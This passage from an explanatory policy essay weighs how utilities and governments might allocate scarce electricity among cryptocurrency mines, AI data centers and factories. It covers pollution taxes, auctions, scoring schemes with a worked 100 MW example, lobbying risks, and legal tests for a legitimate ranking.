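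New technology could also make AI and mining harder to tell apart. Pass, who wrote his paper while consulting for a company in this field, describes computations that secure a blockchain and answer AI requests at the same time. In his illustration, a computer doing both jobs produces 77% as much of each as it would if it did only that job, so its combined output is 1.54 times that of a computer doing one. A utility that ranked AI above mining would have to decide how to classify such a computer.

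### Could prices and pollution taxes do the job?

If customers pay the full cost of their power, including the pollution it causes, their willingness to buy it is evidence that someone values the computation's output. Officials can then charge for the harm and let buyers judge what the output is worth.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have proposed such a charge for both industries. The rates in the table come from *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (Hebous and Vernon-Lin 2024). The rates for mining are slightly higher than the $45 and $87 per MWh in *Cryptocarbon* (Hebous 2023). The comparison with revenue uses TheEnergyMag's estimates for recent mining machines and for companies that rent out AI computing.

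| | Mining | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax for climate damage | $47 per MWh | $32 per MWh |
| Tax including local air pollution | $89 per MWh | $52 per MWh |
| Higher tax as a share of revenue | 50% to 79% | About 5.5% |
| Money raised worldwide per year | $5.2 billion | Up to $18 billion |

The rate for data centers is lower because they tend to be in places with cleaner electricity, not because the IMF authors assumed that AI is more valuable. In an article republished by IPS News, they wrote that the climate impact was a concern "irrespective of their social and economic benefits". But the average cleanliness of the electricity may be the wrong measure, because fossil-fuel plants could supply most of the extra power for a new data center, as George and colleagues found they did for mining.

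Hebous and Vernon-Lin calculated that the higher mining tax would raise miners' average electricity price by 85%, which implies a starting price of about $105 per MWh. In early December 2026, even a recent machine, the Antminer S21 XP, lost money if electricity cost more than $59 per MWh. If one country imposed the $47 tax, the machine's owner could pay only $12 per MWh for the power itself, so most mines there would close or leave. If every country imposed it, miners would switch off machines until the remaining ones earned enough to cover the tax.

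The IMF researchers would prefer a carbon price on the whole economy. A tax on only crypto mining and AI data centers leaves a steel mill on the same grid paying nothing for the same emissions. The Bitcoin Policy Institute made a similar point about New York, where officials had already used a general climate law, rather than a rule about mining, to refuse permits to two gas plants. But under that law, officials in the Greenidge case still had to consider what the power was for.

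Prices weigh different uses well only when they reflect the full cost. Regulated electricity rates usually follow average costs, so they can be far too low when power is scarce. A public hospital with a fixed budget might also lose an auction for power to an advertising company, even if losing power would hurt patients more than advertisers. In a contest like mining, a high bid may reflect only the chance to win a prize that would otherwise go to someone else.

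### What officials know, and who influences them

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can gather everything people know about their own needs and circumstances. Prices let people act on that knowledge without reporting it to anyone. The value of a new technology is even harder for an authority to judge, because its own developers may not know what it will be good for. Puget Sound Energy had no way to know in 2000 that server farms would become a lasting source of demand.

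Officials still have to make some decisions without knowing the future, but some require less foresight than others. During a blackout, they can put a hospital ahead of a chatbot without predicting the next ten years of AI. Ranking two data centers by the value of the models they will train would require forecasts that nobody can make reliably.

Lobbying can also decide how computations are ranked. Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) described companies that spent heavily to obtain scarce import licenses. Companies have a similar reason to lobby for a grid connection at a below-market price. If officials ration cheap power to keep it from a wasteful competition such as cryptocurrency mining, companies may waste money lobbying for it instead.

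Critics and supporters of mining have both described interest groups influencing mining policy. According to Earthjustice, Bitcoin lobbyists largely wrote the Arkansas law that protected miners. The Bitcoin Policy Institute notes that Governor Kathy Hochul had received donations from the mining industry and that she delayed her decision on New York's moratorium because some unions supported mining jobs.

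Rules that ignore what a computation is for also attract lobbyists, as the fight over Ohio's size threshold showed. Charging close to market value for power would do more to reduce lobbying, because companies would have less to gain from favorable treatment.

### Should the state stay neutral?

Bailey and colleagues point out that people have long called each other's energy use wasteful because they value different things. Pacifists object to warships, for example, and some vegans object to factory farms. If a monopoly utility served only the uses that officials approved, people with unpopular tastes could lose access to electricity they need.

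Ronald Dworkin argued in his essay *Liberalism* (1978) that governments should not favor one view of what makes a life good. But he later defended public funding for the arts, and most democracies pay for museums and universities while leaving other activities to the market. Giving a research center cheap power is more like such funding than like a ban on other kinds of computing.

The objection that utilities should be neutral about how customers use power is strongest when a customer would pay the full cost and has no other supplier. In that case, it supports a utility's duty to serve and makes a permanent ban on one lawful use harder to justify than a higher price. The objection is weaker when a company only loses a discount or has to wait for a line the utility hasn't built yet.

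### One hundred megawatts, three applicants

Suppose a utility has 100 MW available at a standard price of $50 per MWh. A cryptocurrency mine, an AI company and a factory each want all of it, and each would use 832,200 MWh a year. The jobs figures are based on Matt Schultz's estimates for mines and converted AI sites, and on AEP Ohio's average for other growing businesses. The other figures are hypothetical.

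| | Mine | AI data center | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the queue | First | Second | Third |
| Most it would pay per MWh | $60 | $110 | $90 |
| Jobs | 10 | 80 | 2,500 |
| Added carbon dioxide per MWh | 0.5 tons | 0.5 tons | 0.2 tons |
| Value per MWh after climate damage at $85 a ton | $17.50 | $67.50 | $73 |

Supplying any of them causes half a ton of emissions per MWh, but the factory would also shut down its gas boilers, which saves 0.3 tons. The $85 is the carbon price needed by 2030, according to the IMF paper.

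Under a first-come queue, the mine gets the power and pays $50. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the AI company gets the power for $90. The utility then earns $33.3 million more a year than it would at its standard price and can use the money to lower other customers' bills.

A carbon tax on all fuels would let the factory outbid the AI company. Power becomes $42.50 more expensive for everyone, but the factory avoids $25.50 of tax on the gas it no longer burns, so it can pay up to $115.50. A tax on electricity alone wouldn't save the factory any tax on gas, so the AI company would still win. The AI company would also win under the broad tax if it could pay $116, which seems quite possible given what AI companies earn from their power.

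Now suppose officials score the applicants, giving 40% of the weight to the price offered, 40% to jobs and 20% to emissions. The best applicant on each criterion gets full marks and the others get a proportion of them. The factory wins with 93 points, ahead of the AI company with 49 and the mine with 30.

Officials might also want to favor local owners. If the factory is the only foreign-owned applicant, and officials weight local ownership and price at 30% each and jobs and emissions at 20% each, the AI company beats the factory by 69 points to 65. The applicants have not changed, so the choice of criteria decided the result.

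| Method | Winner | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Mine | $46.2 million a year in value after climate damage, compared with the factory; 2,490 jobs |
| Auction | AI data center | $4.6 million a year by the same measure; 2,420 jobs |
| Auction with a broad carbon tax | Factory | The AI services, which buyers value more before counting emissions |
| Scoring without local ownership | Factory | The same AI services, plus the time and cost of checking claims |
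| Scoring with local ownership | AI data center | The same as in the auction |

The job losses overstate the harm if many of the workers would find other jobs. The factory may also hire fewer people than promised. The company behind a data center near Grand Rapids, Michigan, promised in 2015 to create 1,000 jobs within ten years but had hired only 26 people by 2022, according to Earthjustice. If the factory fell short by the same proportion, it would employ 65 people. The AI company would then have the higher score under the first set of weights, 88 points to 85, but the utility would already have connected the factory.

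Lobbying would be most tempting if officials chose the winner and still charged the standard price. The AI company would then gain almost $50 million a year by winning, so it could afford to spend heavily on persuading them.

American regulators have tried similar methods for radio frequencies. For decades, the Federal Communications Commission compared rival applicants in hearings. Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the agency should sell the frequencies instead. In the 1980s, the agency gave many licenses away by lottery, which attracted huge numbers of speculators. It began holding auctions in 1994, but the United States still reserves some frequencies for public safety and educational broadcasting. A utility could do the same by setting aside power for a few essential services and auctioning the rest.

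### Tests for a legitimate ranking

A government that ranks uses of electricity should have clear legal authority, give its real reasons and support them with evidence. It should treat similar loads alike, allow independent review and set an end date. These requirements apply to all four judgments, but they matter most when officials judge the value of the output, because they cannot check that value against a meter or a bill.

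*Trust at Scale* cites an argument from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that helps explain why the procedure matters. Hayek thought a government could threaten force without destroying freedom if people knew the rules in advance and could avoid breaking them. A developer who knows before buying land that a utility will not serve cryptocurrency mines can build something else, but Conifex had already applied when British Columbia changed the rules.

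The legislature should specify in law which uses a utility or regulator may favor and for what purpose. Theodore Lowi warned in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that when legislatures delegate broad powers without clear standards, policy gets made by bargaining with interest groups. A statute that lets a cabinet set whatever terms it likes for data centers would survive a court challenge more easily than it would prevent this bargaining.

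Officials should specify which of the four judgments they are making. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, without supplying better ones. Holding officials to their stated reasons would help here too. If a utility says that a mine costs too much to serve, the miner can offer to pay more, but that offer would be pointless if the real objection is that mining is useless.

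A preference that lasts for years should be backed by evidence that it works, not just by a plausible benefit. American radio regulators long favored applicants who promised to manage their own stations. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down that preference, partly because the regulators had no evidence that it achieved its aims. A utility that awards points for promised jobs should likewise count the jobs later and charge more if the company falls short.

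Justice Robert Jackson argued in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949) that officials behave less arbitrarily when they must impose the same rules on everyone. If they can single out a small group, they avoid the political opposition that a general rule would cause. Rules about cost should therefore cover any customer with the same demand and financial risk, including factories. A rule about social value has to distinguish between uses, but it should do so consistently. If a state exempts its own research center, it should also exempt a private center doing the same research.

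Applicants need an independent reviewer who can overturn decisions, so a fairness monitor without that power is not enough. But a court should not redo the whole ranking. Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that court-like procedures are poorly suited to allocating economic resources, because each award affects what remains for everyone else. Judges or regulators can still check whether officials followed the published criteria and had evidence for the scores.

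A ranking of computing uses should have an end date. Lowi proposed that laws creating government agencies should expire after five to ten years unless legislators renewed them. The ranking should probably expire sooner, since the technology and the power supply are changing quickly. If a power shortage is the reason for the ranking, officials can tie the end date to the opening of a new power line or plant. Only the rule for new applicants should expire. Existing connections should stay in place, because a company will not invest in a 30-year building if it might lose its power at the next review.
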